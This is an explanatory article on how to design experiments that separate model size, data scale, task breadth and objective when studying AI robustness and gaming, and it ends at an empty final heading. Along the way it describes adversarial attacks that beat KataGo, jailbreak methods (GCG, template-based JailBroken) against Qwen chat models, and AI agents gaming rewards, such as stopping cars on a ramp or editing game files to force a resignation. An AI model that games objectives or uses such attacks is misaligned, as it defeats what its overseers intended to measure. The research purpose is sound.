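# Experimental designs that vary model size, data scale, task breadth and objective independently

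## The four factors and why robustness claims mix them up

To find out why a machine-learning system behaves as it does, researchers can train several versions that differ in some way and compare the results. They commonly vary the size of the model, the amount of data it learns from, the range of tasks it learns, and the score it is trained to improve. In experimental design, each of these is called a factor, and the values it takes in a study are its levels. If researchers change one factor and keep the other three fixed, they know what caused a difference in behaviour. Comparisons between finished products rarely show this, because the products tend to differ in all four factors at once.

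The claim that simple systems with narrow objectives are robust and hard to game mixes up these factors. Robustness is how well performance holds under attack or when the kind of input changes. Gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. "Simple" can refer to a small model, an objective that fits in one line, or a task with few kinds of input. A system can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a very large network may learn only chess.

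In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) thought the board game Go should favour robustness because the best programs play far better than any human, the rules limit an attacker's moves each turn, and a game with one winner and one loser has no fundamental trade-off between doing well in ordinary play and doing well against an attacker. These reasons concern skill, the task and the objective. None concerns model size, although a reader who hears "simple systems are robust" may well think of size first.

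### What each factor means

Model size is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, these are mainly weights on the connections between small processing units (Our World in Data, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). One can often estimate the count from a description of the network. For example, the open-source Go program KataGo consists mostly of a stack of identical blocks. An ordinary block has two layers of 3×3 filters connecting *c* channels to *c* channels (Wu, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019), or 2 × 9 × *c*² weights. A version with 40 blocks and 256 channels therefore has about 47 million weights.

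Data scale is the number of distinct training examples or, for text, of tokens (words or pieces of words). It is easily confused with the number of training steps, which measures how long training lasts, because the same example can be used many times. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's training uses about 250,000 rows of game data for every million steps, so each row is used about four times. Doubling the steps without adding new games would lengthen training but leave data scale unchanged.

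Task breadth is how many different tasks a system learns and how much they differ. Much of the difficulty with this factor comes from training in stages. Pretraining is a long first stage on a large general collection, usually of text, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage on a smaller set for a particular job, so a system with a narrow job may have had broad training earlier. Breadth can vary even within a single game. KataGo's main networks learn on boards of many sizes and under varying rules, while KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of special-purpose versions, offers one fine-tuned only on 9×9 boards and warns users not to expect it to be any good on other sizes.

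The objective is the loss or reward that training optimises. A loss measures how far an output is from the desired one, and a reward scores an action or a finished attempt. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss or raise the reward. The objective can be much more complicated than the goal it serves. KataGo's goal is to win at Go, but Wu trained it on a loss with terms for predicting the winner and for matching the moves favoured by a search through possible continuations. He added terms for the opponent's reply, the final score and the ownership of each point on the board. In an ablation, a comparison that changes one component and keeps the rest, he removed the ownership and score terms and estimated that they had sped up training by a factor of about 1.65. This estimate is about playing strength, not robustness, but it shows that the choice of objective can matter even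 when the goal stays the same.

### Three systems side by side

When people compare simple with complex AI, they have in mind systems like a spam filter, a Go engine and a general chatbot. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) report figures in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* for a small spam classifier, which they fine-tuned from a Pythia language model, and for Qwen2.5, a family of general language models with chat versions. The Go engine is the 2022 KataGo network that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Its size is estimated above.

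| System | Model size | Data scale | Task breadth | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (smallest Pythia classifier) | 7.6 million parameters | About 300 billion tokens of pretraining text, then 20,000 task examples | One yes-or-no question about emails, after pretraining on general text | Predict the next token, then the correct label |
| Go engine (KataGo, 2022) | About 47 million parameters | 56.6 million games against itself | One game, with several board sizes and rule variants | Predict the winner and the moves that search prefers, plus extra targets |
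| Chatbot (largest Qwen2.5) | 72 billion parameters | 18 trillion tokens of pretraining text | Requests of almost any kind in text | Predict the next token, then several further training stages |

Any two rows differ in every column. If the spam filter resisted attack better than the chatbot, the reason might be its small size, its single question, or the plain objective of its last training stage, and the comparison could not show which. Adding the Go engine would not solve this, because three systems yield only two independent comparisons, and separating four factors takes at least four, even if no factor changes the effect of another. The amounts in the data column are also hard to compare, because nobody knows how to convert games of Go into tokens of text.

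A single system can still refute a strong enough claim. For example, one fragile system with a narrow task disproves the claim that a narrow task guarantees robustness, whatever the system's other properties.

### The Go programs that lost

KataGo is such a system. Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. They kept only the adversary's own moves as training data, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They could query KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary was small, with 6 blocks and 96 channels, or about one million weights by the arithmetic above. Training it took roughly 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

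The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to 4,096 visits per move (visits measure how much KataGo searches), a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best human players. At ten million visits, where a move can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacking program still won 72% of 50 games. But it lost to human amateurs, so it had not become a better Go player. It won by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

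KataGo's extra loss terms complicate its objective, but the weakness also appeared in plainer programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that learned from basic self-play. These rates are low, but far too high for a player that amateurs can beat. The human expert also beat Leela Zero directly.

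Attempts at repair have partly succeeded. KataGo's developer included positions from the attack in its training for 1.4 years, but Tseng and colleagues could still train an adversary that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence on an older network. A new adversary then beat the resulting network in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made this attack harder to scale. The latest network tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's public training run has since passed 106 million games and began switching to transformers in August 2026, so these win rates describe older networks.

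The Go case contradicts the claims that a narrow task or a plain goal, such as winning, is enough for robustness. The two together were not enough either, even with superhuman skill and 56.6 million games of training data. However, all of those games came from the program playing itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this lack of variety is the most likely cause of the weakness.

Wang and colleagues' result does not bear on the comparative claim that a narrow system is *more* robust than a broad one of the same size, with the same amount of data and the same kind of objective, because they attacked no matching broad system. It is also weak evidence about small models, because the main target was a single network that was large by the standards of Go programs. And it leaves open whether simple objectives are hard to game, since KataGo was losing games, not collecting credit for something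 other than winning.

### Confounding, main effects and interactions

Two factors are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can tell their effects apart. In the Go study, for example, Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on earlier versions of KataGo. An attack that worked on the final version also worked well on a version from partway through training, but not on a very early one. The early version had 6 blocks and 45 million training steps, the middle one 20 blocks and 5.3 billion, and the final one 40 blocks and 11.8 billion. The early version may have withstood the attack because it was small or because its training had been short. Five of the versions they used share the 40-block design and range from 5.9 to 11.8 billion steps. Comparing those would keep size fixed, but new games kept arriving during that period, so steps and data scale still rose together.

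The same thing can happen when researchers try to isolate a cause. Tseng and colleagues wanted to know whether the weakness came from convolution, the type of layer used in KataGo, so they trained a Go program that used a transformer instead. The program lost 78% of games to an adversary fine-tuned against it. This is good evidence that the weakness can exist without convolution, but it doesn't show whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks, because the new program had 650 million training steps and the 2022 KataGo network had 11.8 billion.

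A main effect is the change in outcome when one factor changes, averaged over the levels of the others. If fewer attacks succeed against larger models, on average across all the tasks in a study, model size has a main effect on robustness.

An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, for example when extra size protects a model on one task but not on another. Howe and colleagues found this pattern in the Pythia models, which differ in size but share the same training recipe and text. They measured an attack's success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that it turned into errors. On a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion. On spam detection, going from 124 million parameters to 6.7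 billion raised the success rate, and on a task of comparing word lengths, size made no visible difference. Averaging over these tasks would give a main effect that describes none of them well. The layout of the runs determines which effects a study can calculate and which it cannot separate because it left out some combinations, a problem called aliasing.

### Robustness and gaming are different outcomes

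Go also shows the difference between the two outcomes in the original claim. When the adversary beat KataGo with legal moves, KataGo's failure was one of robustness. In *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of gaming by AI agents, an agent has to beat KataGo from a favourable position, and only KataGo's resignation counts as a win. The agent can also edit the game files and KataGo's files, which can change how the game goes. An agent that forced a resignation by editing those files would meet the stated condition without playing good Go. No attacker is involved, and hardening KataGo against the ring of stones would not prevent this kind of win.

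How a factor affects gaming is therefore a separate question. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied it in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulated settings such as traffic control and blood-sugar management. They trained agents to optimise nine flawed rewards, called proxy rewards. They then evaluated the agents using a gold reward, a better measure of the intended goal, which they call the true reward. Their main variable was model size, which they changed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the setting.

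In one traffic simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small models learned to merge their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large models stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. As models grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, abruptly for four of them. In an Atari game where the proxy rewarded surviving with as few shots as possible, larger models mostly flew better, and the true score rose with the proxy. The effect of size on gaming the proxy therefore depends on the objective, which is another interaction between factors.

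Together, the film-review and traffic results suggest that a larger model can be both harder to attack and more prone to gaming. The two studies used different kinds of system, so they cannot show both effects in one model. But an engineer who tested the large traffic controller only for resistance to bad sensor readings could approve it without noticing that it leaves cars parked on the ramp.

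## Choosing a measure that can be compared across models

An experiment that varies only model size can still mislead, because the outcome measure may change with size for reasons unrelated to the property being studied. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs, take more compute to attack, and get further on long tasks. Any of these differences can affect a score meant to measure only robustness or gaming. Extra training data can have the same effects.

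### Scoring attacks only where the model was right

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers decide which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless. The small one gets 600 of 1,000 test items right and the large one gets 700. These figures are close to the 59% and 69% that Howe and colleagues report for their smallest and largest Pythia models on such a task. An attacker then adds text to every item. The attack leaves wrong answers wrong and makes some of the right ones wrong, as follows.

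| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 600 | 700 |
| Of these, wrong after it | 150 | 210 |
| All errors after the attack | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |
| Attack success rate | 150 of 600 (25%) | 210 of 700 (30%) |

The raw error rate makes the large model look more robust, although the attack spoiled a larger share of its correct answers. Howe and colleagues therefore score only the inputs a model got right before the attack, because an error on any other attacked input could come from a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. For chatbots that should refuse harmful requests, they count only the requests the model refused before the attack. This correction matters a great deal for the Qwen2.5 chat models they tested, because before any attack the smallest refused 56% of the harmful requests and the largest 98%.

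Conditioning does not completely remove the influence of ability. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 60% right, so two-thirds of its correct answers are guesses. For a model that gets 70% right, 43% of the correct answers are guesses. If guesses are easier to overturn than knowledge, the weaker model will still look more fragile. The safest comparisons use tasks on which even the smallest model is accurate, such as spam detection, where the smallest and largest Pythia models score 98% and 99%.

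### How much attack to allow

The main attack in that study, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to an input and improves them step by step, using the model's gradients to identify the substitutions most likely to cause an error. Researchers can give every model the same number of steps, but each step takes more computation on a larger model.

Howe and colleagues therefore also state the attack's computation as a fraction of the computation used in pretraining. They count FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Pretraining a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs. Passing *T* tokens through the model takes about 2*NT*, and computing gradients adds about 4*NT*. If an attack step costs *kNT*, where *k* depends on the mix of the two, then *S* steps use this fraction:

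*S* × *kNT* / 6*ND* = *SkT* / 6*D*

All Pythia models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so model size cancels out and a given number of steps is the same fraction of pretraining at every size. Switching between the two measures therefore cannot change the models' ranking. The researchers used this fact to correct a bug that had understated the compute needed for the attack against their largest model.

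Qwen2.5 models were not all pretrained on the same amount of data. Howe and colleagues estimate 18 trillion tokens for the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones. As an invented example, suppose an attack needs 100 steps to succeed half the time against the 0.5-billion model and 80 steps against the 7-billion model, with inputs of equal length. The ranking of the two models can reverse depending on the measure.

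| Measure of the attack needed | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | Harder to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 | 80 | 0.5 billion |
| Fraction of pretraining (steps ÷ trillions of tokens) | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7 billion |
| Total computation (steps × billions of parameters) | 50 | 560 | 7 billion |

Real results can similarly depend on the measure. Howe and colleagues found that, on spam detection, increasing size made some Pythia models easier to fool with the same ten steps of GCG, but larger models always took more total computation to attack.

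The fraction is a poor measure when the experiment varies data scale. If doubling the pretraining data leaves the number of steps unchanged, the fraction halves, and the model with more data looks half as robust. The number of steps is better for measuring how easily a model can be fooled, and total computation is better for estimating what an attacker must pay.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, base their measures on total computation. They plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation used as the attacker is allowed more queries, up to ten. From each curve, they find the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%. They also calculate average efficiency, meaning the risk gained per unit of computation.

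In one experiment, chat versions of Qwen2.5 were attacked with GCG and with JailBroken, which disguises a harmful request using templates such as role-play. As model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, JailBroken's success rate fell from 99% to 94%, while the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 2.8 times. For GCG, the success rate fell from 99% to 73% and the computation rose 20 times. Most of GCG's rise comes from the extra computation in each step, because the larger model is about 15 times the size. The success rates suggest that the larger model was also somewhat harder to fool with GCG, but hardly any harder to fool with templates.

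The result also depends on which computation is counted. The formula in *Risk Under Pressure* gives about 30 trillion FLOPs for one call to the AI judge that checks for success. JailBroken is reported to reach 50% against the smallest model with only 8.2 trillion, so the totals seem to omit part of the judge's computation. Adding a fixed amount to every model's total would shrink the ratios between totals for models of different sizes. A study should report whether it counts the judge's computation, since an attacker may not need the judge.

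A single point on the curve can also be missing or misleading. GCG never reached 50% against Qwen3-4B within ten queries, so Ehghaghi and colleagues record the budget needed to reach it as infinite, a value that can't be averaged with the others. Under another attack, Qwen3-4B was more robust than its safety-trained version at low budgets and less robust at high ones, a reversal that only the full curves show.

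### Accuracy on changed inputs

Ability also affects robustness to new kinds of input. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two image classifiers. Model A scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a test with changed images. Model B scores 90% and 76% on the same tests. Model B does better on the changed images, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for Model A.

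To separate robustness from standard accuracy, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on the changed images from its in-distribution accuracy, meaning its accuracy on images like those it learned from. Effective robustness is the accuracy above this prediction:

ρ(*f*) = acc_changed(*f*) − β(acc_standard(*f*))

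Here *f* is the model and β is the fitted baseline. Suppose the baseline predicts 68% at Model A's standard accuracy and 79% at Model B's. Model A's effective robustness is then +7 points and Model B's is −3. The fit is a straight line only after each accuracy *x* is converted to log-odds, ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that this relation often holds across network designs, training-set sizes and lengths of training. A larger network may therefore score better on changed images while its effective robustness stays near zero, because the gain is about what its higher accuracy on unchanged images predicts. The gain is still real for someone choosing a model to use. Effective robustness matters for testing whether size helps beyond raising general accuracy.

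A method can also raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate. Taori and colleagues found this with models trained to resist small adversarial changes to images. On a test using neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. The researchers call this difference in accuracy relative robustness and recommend reporting it alongside effective robustness.

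The baseline is misleading when models learn from different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the standard test came from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a standard test that does not match its training data. This lowers its predicted accuracy on the changed images, so its actual accuracy looks surprisingly good.

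Their repair is to predict from accuracy on both standard tests at once. If *x* and *y* are these two accuracies, the new baseline is

log-odds of β(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ × log-odds of *x* + *w*₂ × log-odds of *y* + *b*

and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* come from fitting many models. In one comparison, the apparent advantage of ImageNet models over the baseline fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The gains that earlier work had reported for CLIP, a type of model trained on images with captions, also diminished. The repair requires a standard test for each training set and enough models to fit the baseline, and Shi and colleagues used it for only two training sets at a time. It also assumes that these sets resemble each other more than they resemble the changed images.

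Sometimes there is no useful line to fit. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial image distortions and for a tissue-classification task. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse on changed inputs. Researchers should therefore check how well the line fits before treating distance from it as robustness.

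### Measuring gaming

The simplest measure of gaming is the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward:

gap = average proxy reward − average gold reward

This subtraction makes sense only if both rewards use the same scale. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, the proxy was a speed and the goal concerned commuting time, so a researcher would have to plot the two separately or rescale them.

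*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty. It gives AI agents small data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the score on a public test but does not work on a hidden one. The public score is the proxy, and the same calculation on the hidden test is the gold score. On tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap between the two scores was 25 percentage points in runs that AI judges labelled as gaming and 0.5 points in the rest. However, 69% of the other runs also did slightly worse on the hidden test, so a small gap may be ordinary overfitting (fitting accidents of the data). An average gap can also hide a few severe cases among many harmless ones.

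Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, instead look at individual answers. They compare a model before and after reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it to earn a reward. The model answers questions about images and should refuse only the risky ones. Their reward hacking rate is the share of answers after RL that an AI judge labels as gaming:

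RHR = answers labelled as gaming / all answers

This rate gives an unnecessary refusal the same weight as an invented description of an image. It also includes bad habits that the model had before RL. To isolate what RL added, Yao and colleagues define the newly rewarded failure rate, which uses only the questions on which the proxy reward went up:

NRFR = answers labelled as gaming with a higher proxy reward than before / all answers with a higher proxy reward than before

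The NRFR formula does not require the earlier answer to have been good, so an NRFR above RHR does not show that RL is creating new failures, as they conclude it does. Their simplest reward subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 if an answer has more than five words. If a model refused a harmless question in four words before RL and in seven words afterwards, its reward would rise by 0.07. The refusal would count as newly rewarded, although the model had refused both times. NRFR also leaves out gaming that did not raise the proxy. The share of previously acceptable answers that became gaming, analogous to the attack success rate, would measure new failures more directly, but it requires judging the earlier answers too.

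Yao and colleagues also report a "reward-oracle gap", the average change in the judge's score, on a ten-point scale, between answers given before and after RL. Despite its name, it is not the difference between two rewards. In one of their settings, the average rose even though 26% of the answers got worse.

### What an imperfect AI judge does to the numbers

Suppose a judge detects 90% of real gaming but also flags 10% of honest answers. If one model games 10% of the time and another 40%, the judge will report

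0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42%

The order is right, but a difference of 30 points has shrunk to 24. Errors that vary with model size are more harmful. If two models both game 30% of the time, but the larger one writes explanations so convincing that the judge catches only 70% of its cases, the reported rates will be 34% and 28%, and greater size will seem to reduce gaming. Judge error affects NRFR in the same way. Random scoring errors also make some unchanged answers look worse, while a judge biased toward a certain style can shift the average change in score.

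Errors can also build up in attack studies. Ehghaghi and colleagues have a judge check each attempt and stop at the first one it labels a success. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, independently each time, ten attempts would give an apparent success rate of about 40% against a model that gave only safe answers.

Yao and colleagues used a single judge from the same Qwen3-VL family as the models they tested, and acknowledge that its biases may affect the rates they report. Prasad and colleagues used two judges, which agreed on 94% of runs. But on a task whose labels are coin flips, one judge found gaming in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%, mainly because they allowed for different amounts of chance variation. Their Cohen's kappa on that task was 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Changing judges halfway through a study could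 therefore produce a difference that looks like a large effect of model size.

A third judge from an unrelated family gave a similar overall rate, 59.5% against 57.1%. This makes a strong family bias less likely, but judges from different families can still make the same mistakes. Each of the original judges agreed with a human on 19 of 25 cases with clear labels. These cases came from a set chosen mostly for difficulty, so the result probably understates the judges' usual accuracy. A study of model size would need a random sample of human labels at each size to find out whether the judges' errors vary with size.

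### Scores near zero or 100%

An attack that succeeds almost always (a ceiling effect) or almost never (a floor effect) cannot show which of two models is weaker. JailBroken's success rates of 99% and 94% are close to the ceiling, which is one reason the computation needed adds useful information.

The choice of test items can also create a floor. Researchers built the ImageNet-A test from photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower standard accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while more accurate models improve sharply. Researchers who tested only small models might conclude that size has no effect, and those whose models fell on both sides of ResNet-50's accuracy might report a sudden gain in robustness.

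Howe and colleagues avoided such limits by using ten steps of GCG on some tasks and two on others. This keeps differences between model sizes visible within each task, but it confounds the task with attack strength, so a reader cannot use the success rates to decide which task produces the most robust models.

Percentages near 0% or 100% can also create an apparent interaction that depends only on the choice of units. Suppose extra size halves the odds of a successful attack on two tasks, so that the success rate falls from 50% to 33% on one and from 98% to 96% on the other. The effect of size looks much larger on the first task in percentage points, but it is identical in log-odds. Log-odds are infinite at rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so a pilot run should find an attack strength that keeps every model's rate between those limits.

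### Telling honesty from failure to take part

An agent can have a low gaming rate because it did nothing on many of its runs. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest gaming rate of seven agents, 20.8%, while the others ranged from 50% to 76%. But 99 of Kimi's 178 judged runs had no recorded experiments. Among the other 79, its rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50%. The researchers could not tell whether Kimi had made little effort or its provider had returned empty or shortened responses.

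A change in how many runs record experiments can also look like the effect of a treatment. In a follow-up that required agents to judge the validity of each experiment they recorded, Kimi's gaming rate appeared to rise from 5 of 17 matched runs to 12 of 17. However, all 17 new runs recorded experiments, while 46 of Kimi's 90 runs in the original condition recorded none. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the gaming rate across the four agents in the follow-up was 56% both with and without the instruction.

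A study of model size should therefore report how many runs made a real attempt, how many of those gamed the task, and how many runs failed for technical reasons. The rate of gaming among real attempts is still an imperfect comparison, because a small model may make real attempts only on the easiest tasks. Comparing sizes on tasks that all of them attempted reduces this problem, but leaves out the tasks that only the larger models could begin.

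## Choosing between one-at-a-time ablations, full grids and fractional grids

Once researchers have a measure that is comparable across models, they have to decide which versions to train. They can start from one system and change a single factor at a time, train every combination of the chosen levels (a full factorial design, or full grid), or train a balanced selection of those combinations (a fractional factorial design). The three designs differ in how much compute they need and in which effects they can separate.

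An invented example with a known answer makes the differences easy to check. Each of the four factors has two levels, coded −1 and +1.

| Factor | −1 | +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, N | Small | Large |
| Data scale, D | Little | Much |
| Task breadth, B | Narrow | Broad |
| Objective, O | Sound | Exploitable |

The exploitable objective has a loophole that earns reward without the intended work. In this example, the gaming rate in percent is

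30 + 2N − 5D + B + 10O + 6NO

The last term is an interaction, which means the effect of size depends on the objective. The product NO is +1 for a small model with the sound objective and a large model with the exploitable one, and −1 for the other two pairings.

A small, data-rich, narrow system with the sound objective games 18% of the time, and one with all four factors reversed games 54% of the time. The objective accounts for 20 points of the 36-point difference, data for 10, size for 4 and breadth for 2. Each factor contributes twice its coefficient because its code changes by two units. The NO interaction contributes nothing because it is +1 in both systems. Someone who compared only these two systems might wrongly credit the whole difference to simplicity.

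### Changing one factor at a time

A researcher starting from either the 18% system or the 54% system needs four more runs, one for each changed factor. Here is the effect each researcher would infer from moving a factor from −1 to +1, alongside the average effect over all 16 combinations.

| Change | Starting from the 18% system | Starting from the 54% system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large model | −8 | +16 | +4 |
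| Little to much data | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Narrow to broad tasks | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sound to exploitable objective | +8 | +32 | +20 |

The first researcher would report that larger models game less, and the second would report that they game more. Each finding holds for only one objective. Changing the units of measurement would not remove this interaction, because the effect of size reverses direction between objectives.

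Adding up the separate changes also underestimates the combined effect. Starting from the 18% system, the sum is a rise of only 12 points, which would give the opposite system a gaming rate of 30%, but the true rate is 54%. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found that separate gains overestimated the combined effect in systems that fetch documents for a language model to use in its answers. The three techniques with the largest separate gains should together have raised a retrieval score by 47%, but combining them raised it by only 17%. Two of the techniques appeared to do partly the same filtering, so the second had less left to improve.

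One-at-a-time results can mislead other researchers. In *R+R*, Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe collected claims about the settings of DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise to protect the privacy of the training data. Some of the claims came from one-at-a-time experiments, which they note cannot detect interactions and are prone to give incorrect main effects. They tested the claims on 3,822 randomly sampled combinations of settings across several datasets and model designs. They could not consistently confirm the claims about batch size and the number of passes through the data, but they confirmed an interaction between the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the clipping threshold (a limit on how much one example can influence a step).

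Experimenters who miss an interaction can also miss an improvement. In *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, the statistician George Box describes a bearing whose life increased fivefold when engineers raised two design factors together. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades, and he suspects they missed the improvement because they changed only one factor at a time.

Varying one factor at a time can make sense when the goal is to improve a system rather than explain it. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements Than Orthogonal Arrays* used data from five engineering studies to simulate an adaptive version, in which the experimenter adjusts the plan as results come in. Under some conditions, this adaptive method produced better systems on average than balanced fractional grids did.

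In the invented example, a researcher could keep each change that lowers gaming and undo the rest. Starting from the 18% system, this search finds the best of the 16 combinations, a large, data-rich, narrow model with the sound objective, which games 10% of the time. Starting from the 54% system, the result depends on the order of the changes. If the researcher changes the objective first, the search again ends at 10%. If the researcher changes size first, the smaller model games much less under the exploitable objective, so the researcher keeps it and the search ends at 18%.

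### Training every combination

The full grid for the invented example has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 runs, with these gaming rates.

| Data and tasks | Small, sound | Large, sound | Small, exploitable | Large, exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data, narrow | 28% | 20% | 36% | 52% |
| Little data, broad | 30% | 22% | 38% | 54% |
| Much data, narrow | 18% | 10% | 26% | 42% |
| Much data, broad | 20% | 12% | 28% | 44% |

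The eight large models average 32% and the eight small ones 28%, so the main effect of size is 4 points. The same calculation gives −10 for data, 2 for breadth and 20 for the objective. The eight runs where NO is +1 average 36% and the eight where it is −1 average 24%, so the interaction is 12 points. This is half the difference between the effect of size under the exploitable objective (+16) and under the sound one (−8).

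The full grid also uses its runs efficiently, because every run contributes to every estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of results when researchers repeat one combination with new seeds. In the full grid, each effect is a difference between two averages of eight runs, with a standard error of σ/2. In the one-at-a-time plan, each effect is a difference between two single runs, with a standard error of about 1.4σ. To match the grid's precision, the researcher would have to run each of the five systems eight times, for a total of 40 runs, and would still have no estimate of the interaction.

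The main drawback of a full grid is the compute it requires. Testing all four factors at three levels each would take 81 runs, and each additional two-level factor doubles the number. Levy and colleagues' study had eight factors with two to five levels each, which gave 30,720 combinations. They estimated that running them all would take over 40,000 GPU hours.

One way to make a full grid feasible is to run a smaller version first. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5's accuracy on microscope slides depends on the way it receives the images. They ran all 72 combinations of four factors on 100 slides. The most consistent gain came from showing the model all the image patches at once, instead of asking about each patch separately and taking a vote. After confirming this on the full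 set of 934 questions at one standard setting, they dropped voting and ran the remaining 36 combinations in full.

This saved a great deal, since voting required about ten times the resources per slide. But the full-scale results cannot show how voting interacts with patch size, although the small grid had suggested an interaction for cancer grading.

### Training half of the combinations

Eight runs, half the full grid, are enough to estimate all four main effects in the invented example. One suitable half is the set of combinations for which the product NDBO is +1.

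| N | D | B | O | NO | DB | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 28% |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10% |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 22% |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 20% |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 52% |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 26% |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 38% |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 44% |

Each factor is at each level in four runs, and the main effects again come out as 4, −10, 2 and 20. But the columns for NO and DB are identical. The four runs with +1 in these columns average 36% and the other four average 24%. This 12-point contrast could come from an interaction between size and objective, from one between data and breadth, or from any mixture of the two that adds up to 12. This ambiguity, called aliasing, follows from the selection rule, because NO and DB must have the same sign when NDBO is +1. For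 the same reason, ND shares a column with BO, and NB with DO.

The ambiguity also affects predictions for the 18% and 54% systems, neither of which is among the eight runs. A researcher who attributed the contrast to size and objective would predict their rates correctly, while one who attributed it to data and breadth would predict 6% and 42%. Training either system would distinguish these explanations, provided that σ is well below 12 points and there is no other interaction. Training the eight remaining combinations would complete the grid and separate all the effects.

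A fraction's resolution, written as a Roman numeral, indicates how badly it mixes effects. The resolution is the number of factors in the shortest product that the selection holds constant. Here that product is NDBO, so this half has resolution IV. At resolution III, some main effects share a column with two-factor interactions. At resolution IV, no main effects do, but some two-factor interactions share columns with one another. At resolution V, two-factor interactions share columns only with interactions of three or more factors.

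Resolution III can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the researcher considers only narrow tasks and trains the four combinations for which NDO is +1:

- large model, much data, exploitable objective: 42%
- large model, little data, sound objective: 20%
- small model, much data, sound objective: 18%
- small model, little data, exploitable objective: 36%

The two data-rich models average 30% and the other two average 28%, so extra data seems to increase gaming by 2 points. The true effect is −10 points, but the estimate also includes the 12-point interaction between size and objective because the two effects share a column in the design.

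### When a fraction is safe

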